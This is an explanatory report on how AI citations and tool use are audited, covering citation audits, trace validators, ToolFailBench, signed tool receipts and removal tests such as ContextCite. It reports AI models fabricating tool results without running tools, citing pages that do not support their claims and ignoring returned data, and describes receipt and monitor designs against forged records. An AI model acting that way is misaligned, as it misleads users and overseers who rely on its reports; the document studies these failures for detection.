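A citation can fail because the page does not exist, does not contain the claim, or contains the claim but is a poor source for it. A single failure rate does not distinguish these problems, which have different remedies.

An AI model that writes a link's address itself can produce a plausible one that never existed. If the surrounding software instead copies the address from the search results, the page at least existed when the search engine last visited it. In the Tow Center's test, 154 of Grok-3's 200 responses linked to an error page, and more than half of Gemini's links were also broken or fabricated. A reader cannot tell from an error page whether the publisher removed the article or the model made up the address. An archived copy would prove that the page once existed, but web archives miss many pages, so the lack of a copy is only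 weak evidence that the model made up the address.

The auditor's software also fails to read some cited pages. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues could not read about 15% of the links they collected, because the page was missing or behind a paywall. Xu and colleagues left out social media and retried failed pages in a full browser, after which fewer than 1% of the pages they tried remained unreadable. The two audits also covered different products, but an audit that counted every unreadable page as a dead link would include some failures caused by its own crawler.

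Even when a cited page exists, it may not mention the claim or may contradict it. One AI Overview listed AXS as a ticket seller for the Coachella festival, but none of the cited pages mentioned AXS. Another described Artemis II as a mission that orbits the Moon, but according to a cited page, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Readers who open the cited pages can discover the Artemis error, but they still can't tell whether AXS sells Coachella tickets.

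A page can also contain the claim and still be a poor source. The Tow Center found tools that cited syndicated or copied versions of articles instead of the originals. Such a copy would pass a support check because it contains the same words, but the original publisher loses the credit and the visit. A page with false information also passes if it agrees with the answer. In Oumi's test, an AI Overview gave the wrong opening year for the Bob Marley Museum, drawing on a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page with conflicting information.

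Source quality therefore needs a separate measure. Xu and colleagues used expert and public ratings of websites, on a scale from 0 to 1. The pages that AI Overviews cited averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all the ordinary results on the same search page. However, the first three ordinary results, which people are most likely to read, scored slightly higher than the overviews' sources.

One answer in the EBU and BBC study combined several of these failures. Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Gemini answered that he allegedly had, and it credited a Radio France segment, but its link led to a video from *The Telegraph* that contained none of the information. The segment was satire, so the correct link would not have been much better. Gemini also credited a Wikipedia page without linking to it. That page attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and pointed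 to a paywalled *Le Monde* article.

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

Taken at face value, the headline figures suggest that AI Overviews are far more reliable than the other products. But the figures do not measure the same thing:

| Audit | What it counts | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tow Center (published March 2025) | Responses about one known article | Wrong identification | Over 60% |
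| SourceCheckup (published 2025) | Responses | Any part not fully supported | 50% to 90% |
| EBU and BBC (May–June 2025) | Answers | A significant sourcing issue | 31% |
| DeepTRACE, research modes (August 2025) | Relevant statements | No support in any listed source | 12.5% to 97.5% |
| Oumi (February 2026) | Correct answers | Linked pages do not fully support the answer | 56% |
| Xu and colleagues (March–April 2026) | Claims | No cited page supports the claim, or pages conflict with it or each other | 11% |

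The same verdicts can produce a much higher failure rate when counted per answer instead of per claim. In the study of AI Overviews, 11% of claims failed, but 58% of overviews contained at least one failed claim. Neither rate can be calculated from the other alone, because the relationship depends on how failures are distributed. If failures were spread randomly across claims, an overview with 13 claims, about the average, would have a 22% chance of containing none. In fact, 42% of the overviews contained none, because failures tend to cluster in the same answers.

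Xu and colleagues mention a 2025 evaluation in which 50% to 90% of "response statements" lacked full support. SourceCheckup reports the same range, but for whole responses. If Xu and colleagues meant SourceCheckup, they got the unit wrong, and their comparison makes the earlier models look much worse than they were.

The choice of questions matters about as much. Journalists in the EBU and BBC study found significant issues other than sourcing in 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?", but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Including more questions of one type could therefore change an audit's average a lot. SimpleQA contains only questions that at least one AI model had failed, while trending searches include many easy ones about sports and entertainment.

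The definition of failure also determines whether a misplaced citation counts. Xu and colleagues compared each claim with every page the overview cited, so a claim passed even if the supporting link was beside a different sentence. DeepTRACE's citation accuracy would count that link as a failure. A reader of such an overview may have to open as many as eight pages, instead of one, to find the support. The audits also differ on partial support, since "vague" support passes in one and an answer without full support fails in another.

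Different judges in the same study can rate the same assistant quite differently. The BBC's journalists found significant issues in about half of Gemini's answers, while the figure across all 22 broadcasters was 76%. This gap may not be due to stricter judging, because the broadcasters worked in different languages and asked for different sources.

The products also change. Oumi ran two rounds only four months apart, with the same benchmark and the same checker, and the share of correct answers that lacked full support rose by 19 percentage points. Repeated rounds like these are the most useful comparison the audits offer, because they show whether a product improved on a fixed test. They don't show why, since Google may have changed the search, the model and the layout of links at the same time.

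### What an outside check can and cannot establish

A good audit estimates how often a user who follows the links will find the claim there. This matters most to the few people who follow links. *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, The Decoder's summary of the Reuters Institute's survey for 2026, reports that only 4% of respondents in 27 markets said they always or often click from a chatbot to the original source. The share among people who use chatbots for news must be higher, because many respondents do not, but most readers see the citation without opening the page.

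Like any support check, an audit does not show whether the assistant used the cited page. Some of the 89% of claims that passed in AI Overviews may have come from the model's memory or from pages it read but did not cite. A failed claim is slightly more informative, because a fact is unlikely to have come from a page that never mentions it. Oumi's figure could have risen because a newer model learned more facts in training and relies on memory more often, or because it reads more pages and links to the wrong ones.

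An assistant may have used a page even when the page does not support its claim. When asked which river lies west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, an AI Overview found the right tourism website but misread it and named the Neuse River instead of the Little River. The page probably influenced the answer, even though it did not support it. Conversely, in the weather summaries, the overview gave a correct temperature from a data feed and cited a web page it may not have needed.

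It is sometimes unclear how an assistant could have read the page it cites. *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* (Tobitt, 2026) describes how IPPR, a British think tank, counted more than 2,500 links in October and November 2025. BBC articles made up 31% of Perplexity's links to publishers, although the BBC instructs Perplexity's crawler not to access its site. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has accused Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers. Perplexity says that it respects instructions not to crawl and that it also works with outside crawling companies. It may have obtained the BBC's pages through one of these companies, or seen only a headline and snippet in a list of results. An auditor can't tell which by opening the link, because it leads to the same BBC article in either case.

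## Checking the record of tool calls

A company that runs an assistant can answer some questions that an outside auditor can't, because it has the trace, a log of the assistant's tool calls and their results. The trace shows whether the assistant opened an article or saw only its headline in a list of search results. A grader can also use it to follow a value in the answer back to the tool result it came from.

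### Following a temperature back to its source

Suppose someone asks an assistant for the current temperature in Mumbai in degrees Fahrenheit. The assistant has a weather tool that takes the name of a city and returns the conditions there, with the temperature in Celsius. In this invented trace, it sends the tool the city "Mumbai" and gets back 31°C, 70% humidity and haze. It might then write "It is 88°F in Mumbai" or "It is 84°F in Mumbai". The grader checks either answer in four steps:

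1. Did the right tool run? The trace has one completed call to the weather tool. A request that the software never carried out would not count.
2. Were the arguments right? The city was Mumbai. If it had been Pune, even a perfectly copied temperature would answer a different question.
3. Did the tool return this value? The result contains neither 88 nor 84, so neither answer is a direct copy.
4. Does a correct calculation lead from the result to the value? 31°C is 87.8°F, which rounds to 88, so "88°F" passes. 84°F is about 29°C, and nothing in the result gives that figure, so "84°F" fails.

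The failing answer is plausible, since Mumbai is often that warm, and it might be closer to the true temperature than the tool's reading. It fails because the assistant presents it as the current reading, though no tool returned it. A reader who sees only the answers cannot tell which one came from the tool.

### A validator that reads the trace

Gurram (2026) turned these steps into a program in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*. The study covers 13 models that used simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. All the tools except the calendar always return the same result for the same arguments, so a program can work out what the correct call would have returned. Gurram reran 10,396 recorded calls in the simulator, and every result matched the log except for the dates in forecasts.

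The validator has four parts. An outcome counts as correct only if the trace passes every part that applies:

| Part | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Tools | Every required call ran, in the right order where the order matters. |
| Arguments | Each call used the right values, such as the city or the date. |
| State | If the task was to change something, such as a calendar, exactly the right changes happened. |
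| Answer | Every required value is present, and each value comes from the correct tool result, the question, or a simple calculation such as an average or a unit conversion. |

The validator scores traces without a person or language model, and Gurram used it to re-score 33,583 of them. For 12,673 of these, only the final answer remained, so the validator could check the reported values but not the tool calls.

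Two older methods compared each answer with a stored reference text that described the task but did not give the answer, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai" for a weather question. One method, string matching, accepted an answer if it shared even one of the reference's first longer words, so "The weather in Mumbai is 84°F" would pass regardless of what the tool had returned. The other method took a majority vote of three language-model judges, which compared the answer with the same reference.

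Gurram applied all three methods to the same traces from seven models, with 306 traces per model except o3-mini, which had 35. The last column covers traces in which the model stated a result although no call had run, or claimed to have made a change that never succeeded.

| Model | Correct by string matching | Correct by judges' vote | Correct by validator | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 54.3% | 48.6% | 77.1% | 5.7% |
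| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.2% | 34.0% | 69.3% | 8.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74.2% | 43.1% | 66.3% | 12.7% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 60.8% | 20.6% | 56.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 68.3% | 30.4% | 47.1% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.6% | 28.1% | 32.7% | 12.1% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 63.4% | 29.4% | 5.6% | 51.0% |

Gemini-2.0-Flash scored 63.4% under string matching and 5.6% under the validator. It called no tool in 94% of these traces, but its answers mentioned the right city or event, which was enough for string matching. The two methods also ranked the models in almost unrelated orders.

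The validator could be wrong, so Gurram compared it with the majority verdict of three human annotators on 85 traces. The validator and the majority disagreed on 18. The correct tool results supported the validator in 16 of these, and the other two were ambiguous. In eight of the 18, the model had described a plausible result without running a tool. The annotators had seen only the reference texts, so they could not have noticed this. However, only one person reviewed the disagreements, and Gurram developed the validator's rules while looking at some of the same data.

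The benchmark's answer key was a bigger problem. Gurram's validator could check 945 tasks, and for 360 of them the stored list of correct calls contradicted the question, for example by naming a different product. The validator works out the correct calls from the question instead. Using the stored lists would have lowered average accuracy from 46.8% to 27.5% by counting errors in the key as model errors.

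Gurram also tried a simple monitor that withheld any answer containing a number that no tool had returned. For GPT-4o-mini, it withheld 62 answers. Only about a quarter of these were wrong, compared with more than half of the model's answers overall. The monitor had flagged list numbering and parts of dates. Answers were labeled right or wrong by string matching, so the exact rates are doubtful, but the false alarms show why a grader has to distinguish between kinds of numbers.

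### Results reported without a call

Gurram used a set of rules to count how often each of the 13 models reported a tool's result when no tool had run. The rate was 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, 38.5% for Gemini-2.0-Flash and 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. A language-model judge also classified about 96% of the flagged traces as fabricated, but the rules missed roughly a third of the cases the judge found, so the true rates may be higher.

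Much of this fabrication came from the harness, the software that runs the model and carries out its tool calls. Gurram's harness checked for a final answer before checking for a tool call. If a model wrote both at once, the harness accepted the answer and stopped without running the call. This happened in 462 of the 469 traces in which a proprietary model ran no tool. The model had requested the temperature and then, without waiting for the result, written the temperature it expected.

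A different harness can change the results considerably. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of traces with this harness and in 93.5% through an interface designed for tool calls. This harness also didn't tell the models which arguments each tool accepts. When Gurram added that information, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy under the validator rose from 28.2% to 54.5%. Using simulated tools seems to matter less. In a pilot with four OpenAI models on other tasks, the fabrication rate was 13.8% with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones.

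The study is a preprint by a single author, and all 13 models date from 2025 or earlier. Gurram has withdrawn several claims from two earlier versions, which relied on the reference texts. The rates are weak evidence about current assistants. The finding about method is better supported, because it comes from comparing different ways of scoring the same traces.

### The effect of one wrong argument

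Gurram also measured how much damage a single wrong argument does. Seven models each attempted the same tasks twice. In one run, the harness replaced one argument in the model's first tool call with a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester instead of London, before running the call. The model could not prevent the error, but it could notice that the result was for the wrong city and call the tool again.

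Across 1,085 pairs of runs, the validator's error rate rose by 22.0 points, from about 52% to about 74%. In the 376 pairs where the altered run had at least one completed call and no rejected ones, it rose by 44.7 points. On the full set, the three language-model judges showed an increase of only 2.5 points, which chance could explain, and string matching showed a decrease of 3.2 points. The judges never saw the tool results, so they couldn't tell whether a temperature was for Manchester or London. Their result is therefore weak evidence about a judge that can read the trace. Experiments with planted errors test that kind of judge directly.

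The 22.0 points measure failed tasks, which don't always involve false answers. The validator counts an outcome as wrong if the model never repeats the altered call correctly, whatever it then tells the user. Of the 286 pairs that went from right to wrong, 157 ended without a correct repeat of the call, and in 135 of those the answer also contained values that the correct result did not support. In another 39, the model refused to answer. If a model declines to use a result for the wrong city, for example, it fails the task but doesn't mislead the user.

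Two models hardly changed, but only because they ran few tools. Gemini-2.0-Flash ran no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs, and GPT-4o-mini mostly wrote calls that the software rejected or never ran. A wrong argument cannot do harm if the call never runs, so a robustness test that ignores the trace would reward a model for making up its results.

### Skipped tools, ignored results and fabricated output

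A developer needs to know whether a wrong answer came from a tool that never ran or from a result that the assistant disregarded. Soni (2026), in *ToolFailBench*, gives these failures separate labels. The benchmark has 750 tasks that need a tool and 250 that do not, in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. The tools are simulated, and they return values that differ from what the model probably learned in training, so an answer from memory will not match. Each trace from a task that needs a tool gets one of four labels:

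- *Correct*: the right call ran, and the answer uses the returned data.
- *Skipped tool*: no valid call ran.
- *Ignored result*: the call ran, but the answer does not use what it returned.
- *Fabricated output*: the call ran, but the answer adds details that the result does not contain, such as a date or a status.

A rule-based program and two language-model judges vote on the label. Soni tested 19 models, among them these six:

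| Model | Correct | Skipped tool | Ignored result | Fabricated output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75.8% | 17.5% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% |

Not calling the tool was the most common failure for every model except Llama-3.1-8B, which often called the tool but then left out what the tool returned. Calling tools more often does not solve the problem, since Llama-3.1-70B also called a tool in 78% of the tasks that needed none.

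The rates of fabricated output, at most 2.4%, may understate how often these models invent results, because a model that makes up a result without calling the tool, as many did in Gurram's study, counts here as having skipped the tool. Two models that Soni left out of the main ranking made no valid calls, yet some of their answers named a tool as the source of plausible values. A model that declined to answer would get the same label. To separate invention from refusal, a grader has to read the answer as well as the list of calls.

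The median rate of ignored results was 12.2% in finance and 0.7% in cybersecurity, as measured by the rule-based program alone and excluding the two Llama models. Soni suggests that remembered share prices and financial ratios compete with the values from the tool. The benchmark cannot confirm this, because it records which value the model reported but not where the value came from. It also covers only single questions with no follow-up.

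A tool can also run and return nothing usable. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) tests this with eight kinds of failure in 16 domains, and leaves the model no other way to get the missing value. Whether a model reported the problem honestly depended mainly on whether the tool signalled that it had failed. The study also audited nine widely used agent frameworks and found that none specifies what the model should do when a tool fails.

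*The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) likewise scores the call and the use of its result separately. Kimi-k2.5, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, made about 60% of the required calls correctly and averaged 3.7 out of 5 for keeping its claims to what the tools had returned. Kimi-k2.5 also wrote the tasks and simulated the tools, so the scores are only a rough guide to its work with real software.

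### Tying each sentence to a tool result

Tracing is easier if the assistant records where each sentence comes from as it writes. In *TRACER*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained a model to do this for questions about images. For each sentence, the model names the tool call it relied on, the relevant part of the result, and whether the sentence is a quotation, a compression or an inference. In the Mumbai example, "It is 31°C" would be a quotation and "It is hot and hazy" a compression. "It is 88°F" would be an inference, because the reader has to convert the temperature to confirm it.

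A verifier then checks that the record has the right format, that the named call took place, that its result contains the cited evidence, and that the evidence supports the sentence in the stated way. During the last stage of training, even a correct answer earned no reward if any of its records failed a check. This stage raised the accuracy of the records from 77.5% to 93.6% and the accuracy of the answers from 73.6% to 78.2%. The model also made fewer tool calls, because the reward favoured calls that supported a sentence. Since the training rewarded records that pass such checks, a different checker would better measure how much the records improved.

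A valid record shows that the named result supports the sentence, but it is still the model's own account of where the sentence came from. A citation to a tool call could therefore be post-rationalised, just as a citation to a web page could. To guard against this in their training examples, Yu and colleagues removed each cited piece of evidence in turn and discarded the example if the answer and its record stayed the same. This improves the examples but does not test whether the trained model relies on the evidence it names.

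### Where errors arise among several agents

Some research assistants divide the work among several agents, each a language model with its own instructions. Typically, a searcher summarizes web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into a report. Errors in a fact or its citation can arise at each handover. Checking the finished report against the web pages can reveal an error, but not the handover at which it arose.

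Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compare each agent's output with what that agent received. For example, suppose the orchestrator receives these notes: "The bridge opened in 1937 [1]. Its main span is 4,200 feet long [2]. It cost $35 million." It could then make four kinds of error:

| Error | Sentence in the report |
|---|---|
| Hallucination: the notes do not support the sentence. | The bridge opened in 1936 [1]. |
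| Reliance on uncited input: the notes support it but give no source. | The bridge cost $35 million [1]. |
| Uncited output: the orchestrator drops the citation. | The bridge opened in 1937. |
| Insufficient citations: the orchestrator drops one of several. | The bridge opened in 1937 and has a main span of 4,200 feet [1]. |

To find where an error began, the method starts with an unsupported sentence in the final report and tests the agent that wrote it. If that agent handled its input correctly, the method moves back to the agent that supplied the input, and so on until it finds an error or reaches a web page.

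Hirsch and colleagues applied this to three open-source systems, using 20 research questions. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports arose at the orchestrator, and about 70% of the orchestrator's errors concerned citations rather than invented content. In MS-Agent, 52.6% of the errors arose at the orchestrator and the rest at the agent that writes the chapters. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, all the errors arose at the orchestrator, and nearly all were hallucinations, often a precise statistic attached to a source that does not contain it.

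AI-Q's researcher made mistakes in 70.8% of the sentences that Hirsch and colleagues sampled, compared with 30.9% for its orchestrator. Fewer of the final report's errors are traced to the researcher, partly because many of its notes never reach the report. The method may also contribute. It works backwards and stops at the first error it finds, so if both agents mishandle a fact, it counts the error only against the orchestrator. The 84.7% may therefore include errors that began with the researcher.

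The judge, GPT-5 mini, gave the same label as human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences. Hirsch and colleagues used the results to try two changes to AI-Q. Citation recall on 50 questions rose from 64.5% to 69.6% when they told the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. It was 69.7% when they gave the orchestrator extracts from the sources instead of the researcher's notes. Each of these averages has a standard error of three to four points, so the improvement is uncertain.

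General language-model judges can also search a trace for errors, and they seem to do better with a narrow task. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave each of several judges one aspect of the trace to check. For example, the judge for tool calls checks whether the arguments make sense and whether the assistant interpreted the results faithfully. In 59 traces where experts had marked 281 errors, the judges together found 95% of the errors and correctly located 86% in the trace. A single judge with a general prompt found 55% and located 49%. However, several judges have more chances to flag each error, and these figures do not count false alarms.

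### Signed records of tool execution

All these checks depend on the trace being genuine. But a model can write text that looks like a tool result, and anyone with access to a log file can edit it. A signed record, or receipt, guards against both.

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes one such system. The software that carries out the model's tool calls also writes a receipt for each one. The receipt records the tool's name, the time, the number of results, some key facts from the output, and hashes of the input and output. A hash is a short code computed from data, and any change to the data almost certainly changes the code. The software signs the receipt with a secret key. The model does not have the key, so it cannot produce a valid receipt for a call that did not happen.

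The model labels each claim in its answer with the receipt the claim relies on, and a program compares the two. If the claim is that Alice sent five emails but the receipt records three, the program flags the claim. It also flags references to receipts that do not exist. For a claim that a search found nothing, the program checks that the recorded number of results is zero.

Basu tested the system on 1,200 synthetic answers with a planted error and 600 without. It caught 94.2% of invented tool calls, 87.6% of wrong counts and 78.4% of invented sources, and raised a false alarm on 4% of the clean answers. The overall detection rate of 91% looks too high, because the six types of error are equally common and their detection rates average 87%. Real errors may also be subtler than planted ones. A misleading paraphrase, for example, can agree with every count and fact on the receipt.

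*Verifiability-First Agents* (2025) proposes a similar design, in which a layer signs a receipt for every external call and adds it to a log for separate auditing programs. The receipts in *Epistemic Guard* (2026) also distinguish a call that the software rejected before running it from one that ran and failed. An assistant might describe both as "the booking didn't work", but only the call that ran could have changed anything.

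*Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone could present a valid citation from one answer with a valid trace from another. Its receipts therefore tie together the exact words of the claim, the supporting passage, the version of the source and the preceding steps. In tests where the researchers moved a claim from one record to another, a citation stored beside a separate trace exposed the swap only 18% of the time, compared with 99% for the combined receipt.

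Hu and colleagues treat support as a separate question, because a receipt can be intact even when the passage doesn't support the claim. Their system rejected all 144 records they had tampered with, but its simple word-matching test for support accepted all 16 false claims they had written to fool it. The test passes a claim if at least half of the claim's words appear in the passage, so "The bridge opened in 1936" would pass even if the passage read "The bridge opened in 1937."

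Signing also shifts trust to whoever runs the recording software. A company that holds the key could sign a false record, and a tool that returns wrong data will still get a valid receipt.

### Available, but not necessarily used

A genuine and complete trace shows that a result was available before the assistant wrote its answer, but not that the assistant used it. The trace is more useful for ruling out reliance, because if no tool ran and a page's text appears nowhere earlier in the trace, the assistant cannot have taken a claim from that page while answering.

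When a value in the answer does match a tool result, the strength of the evidence depends on how easily the assistant could have produced the value without using that result. It could hardly guess a twelve-digit order number, but a sensible guess at the temperature in Mumbai will sometimes fall within the one degree that Gurram's validator allows. The assistant may also remember the value. If it opens a page that gives 1937 as the opening year of the Golden Gate Bridge and then answers 1937, the record is the same whether it used the page or answered from memory.

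## Removing a source to see whether the answer changes

A researcher who can rerun the assistant can go beyond the trace by deleting a page and asking the same question again. This is the removal test:

1. Save the question, the sources and the answer.
2. Delete one source and leave everything else as it was.
3. Run the model again on what remains.
4. Measure how much the answer changed.

### Measuring the change

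A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A researcher with access to these probabilities can calculate how likely the model was to write the original answer, with and without the source. Write *R* for the answer, *Q* for the question, *C* for all the sources and *s* for the deleted one:

effect(*s*) = log p(*R* | *C*, *Q*) − log p(*R* | *C* without *s*, *Q*)

If the probability of "1937" is 0.90 with the page and 0.09 without it, the effect is log(0.90/0.09), or about 2.3 in natural logarithms. An effect of zero would mean the page made no difference.

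*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) applies the same formula, averaged over the tokens, to agent traces. It deletes one earlier component from the trace and calculates how likely the agent's recorded action still is. The agent doesn't act again, so it can't run a new search and find another page with the same date.

Many products show only the assistant's text, so the researcher has to run the question several times with the source and several times without it, and can report the share of runs in which the answer changes. If the answers vary even when the source stays the same, the distance between the two sets of answers is a better measure. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, use total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in each answer's share of runs. Suppose the assistant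 answers 1937 in 18 of 20 runs with the page and declines in the other two, but answers 1937 in only 11 of 20 runs without the page and declines in the other nine. Each response's share differs by 0.35, so the distance is half of 0.70, or 0.35.

Comparing the text of answers written with and without a source is a less sensitive test than comparing word probabilities. If deleting a page lowers the probability of a word from 0.9 to 0.6, as in an example from *ProvenAI*, a model that always picks the likeliest word will still write the same answer.

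### Necessity and sufficiency

A source is necessary if the assistant loses the answer without it, and sufficient if the source alone yields the answer. *SelfCite* (2025), a method for training models to cite, scores the cited sentences *E* on both. With the question left out for brevity:

necessity = log p(*R* | *C*) − log p(*R* | *C* without *E*)

sufficiency = log p(*R* | *E*) − log p(*R* | *C*)

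A sufficiency score of zero or more means the cited sentences alone make the answer at least as likely as all the sources do. The training reward is the sum of the two scores.

A source can be necessary without being sufficient. A model that doesn't know the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo needs two documents to answer the question about the date of the coup there, so neither document is sufficient alone. When two pages both give 1937, either one is sufficient, so neither is necessary.

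Sufficiency also needs a comparison with no sources at all, since a model that remembers 1937 will give that year whichever page it receives. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, build this comparison into their scores. They rank the passages by estimated contribution and measure the model's accuracy with all the passages, with none, with only the top-ranked ones, and with all except those:

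sufficiency = (top only − none) ÷ (all − none)

necessity = (all − all except top) ÷ (all − none)

In one test, Qwen3-32B answered cybersecurity questions with six passages each. The three passages that one method ranked highest had a sufficiency of 1.00, meaning that they alone gave the model the full benefit of all six. Their necessity was 0.44, meaning that deleting them removed less than half of that benefit, because the other three supplied much of the same information.

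### How ContextCite estimates contributions

Deleting one sentence at a time takes many runs when the sources are long. In TyDi QA, a set of questions about whole Wikipedia articles, the average article has 166 sentences. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, need far fewer runs because they delete many sentences at once:

1. Split the sources into sentences and choose the statement in the answer to explain.
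2. Draw a random subset of the sentences, keeping each with a probability of one half.
3. Calculate how likely the model is to make the same statement from that subset.
4. Repeat this with at least 32 subsets.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the probability from which sentences were present.
6. Read each sentence's weight in the linear model as its contribution.

For *d* sentences, the linear model is

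log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + … + *w*_d*v*_d

where *p* is the probability of the statement and *v*ᵢ is 1 if sentence *i* was present and 0 if it was not. The left side is the log-odds, which can take any value, whereas a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. A weight of 3.9 means, for example, that adding the sentence raises the probability from 50% to 98%.

In an example about the weather in Antarctica, the context had 98 sentences and ContextCite used only 32 subsets of them. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 results, so ContextCite uses LASSO, which penalises large weights and sets most weights to exactly zero. This works if each statement depends on only a few sentences, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues found was usually true. In the Antarctic example, two sentences accounted for most of the effect, and the results fell into four clusters, depending on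 which of the two were present.

The researchers tested ContextCite on two small models, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three benchmarks. With 32 subsets, it matched or beat both deleting sentences one at a time and methods based on the model's internal attention weights or on similar wording. Methods were scored on how well they predicted the effects of deletion, so the results show that ContextCite is an efficient removal test but don't show whether removal measures reliance correctly.

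In a more independent check, the researchers tested whether ContextCite could identify malicious instructions they had planted in the sources, which had changed the answer. ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time, although some test sets had only about 20 examples.

The method can miss a source that influences a statement through an earlier part of the answer. Suppose an answer says "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." ContextCite scores each statement given the answer so far, and the model can work out the age from its own first sentence. The age may then appear to have no source, even though the birth year came from one.

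### ProvenAI's three scores

*ProvenAI* combines removal with separate scores for the answer and its citations. It tested Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on 7,405 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. The model received ten retrieved documents per question and could cite two. It answered 53.53% correctly, and its average score for citing the expected titles was 71.55%. Subtracting one figure from the other doesn't give the share of questions with good citations and wrong answers, because the first counts whole answers and the second gives credit for partial matches.

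Since the software did not expose the model's probabilities, the third score compares texts:

influence = 0.8 × change in the answer's words + 0.2 × change in the citations

Each change is 1 minus the overlap, which is the number of items the two versions share divided by the number of distinct items that appear in either. A document counts as influential if its score is at least the median for its question and at least a fixed minimum. Each document gets one of four labels, depending on whether it is influential and whether the model cited it.

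The removal results come from a single question, because testing ten documents takes 11 runs instead of one, and the full evaluation therefore left removal out. The question was whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly answered that both were American and cited the two expected articles:

| | Influential | Not influential |
|---|---|---|
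| Cited | 1 | 1 |
| Not cited | 7 | 1 |

*ProvenAI* calls this a gap between citation and influence. However, the ten influence scores averaged 0.97 out of 1, so the lowest must have been at least about 0.65. Removing the cited document labelled as not influential therefore still changed more than half of the words in the answer. Such large changes for nearly every document suggest that the score mostly measured rewording. For example, "Both directors were American" and "Yes, they shared a nationality" have no words in common but answer the question in the same way. The result is weak evidence that seven uncited documents helped to produce the answer.

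### When removal gives the wrong result

Even a perfect measure of change can mislead. In each of these cases, the assistant answers that the Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937 and cites a page that says so, and the researcher then deletes that page:

| Where the date came from | What happens without the page | What the test wrongly suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant read it on the page but also remembers it. | It answers 1937 from memory. | It did not use the page. |
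| The assistant read it on the page, and a second page also gives it. | It answers 1937 from the second page. | It did not use the first page. |
| The assistant remembered it, but its instructions are to answer only with a source. | It declines to answer. | It took the date from the page. |

In the first two cases, the answer has more than one cause, and any one of them would be enough. In the third, the page helped cause the answer, but only by permitting it. Such instructions are common. Cohen-Wang and colleagues themselves, in one experiment, told the model to say so if the context did not contain the answer.

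Trinh and colleagues tested the first case by controlling what the models knew. They trained three open models further on a set of cybersecurity documents and compared four attribution methods before and after. The three methods that measure changes in the answer's probability, including ContextCite, tended to give the same passages lower scores after the training, when the models knew more of the passages' content.

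The researchers also tested whether a low score for a relevant passage might show that the model already knew its content. For each question, they mixed three passages from the training documents with three from documents left out of that training, and used the scores to guess which were which. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The split is imperfect, though, because the models may have seen some of the left-out material in their original training.

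The second case is common in long documents, where the summary may repeat a figure from a chart. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, looked for such copies in a benchmark of questions about long PDFs. In their main sample, 19.5% of the questions depended on a fact that also appeared outside the evidence the benchmark had marked. Copies were most common in financial reports, where they affected 14 of 26 questions. A language model did the labelling, and two people who checked a sample found that it had missed some copies, so the true rate is probably higher.

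The researchers then took questions whose input contained a copy and that the model had answered correctly. They covered first only the marked evidence, then every copy they knew of:

| Model | Correct answers tested | Still correct with the marked evidence covered | Still correct with every known copy covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2% | 31.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9% | 30.8% |
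| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76.0% | 20.0% |

For 41% to 56% of the answers, covering the marked evidence made no difference, but covering every copy of it made the answer wrong. A researcher who ran only the first test would have concluded that these answers did not depend on the document. Some answers stayed correct in both tests because the value was still visible in a figure or logo. The samples are small, but the effect is much larger than that of covering an equal area of random text, which changed 3.7% to 10.1% of results.

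Redundancy can also distort a benchmark that uses removal to find its evidence. Yuan and colleagues examined one that kept 68% of the eligible questions whose evidence had no copies, but only 37% of those whose evidence had copies. CiteVQA also used removal to choose its evidence, so it may have a similar bias, but Yuan and colleagues did not check it.

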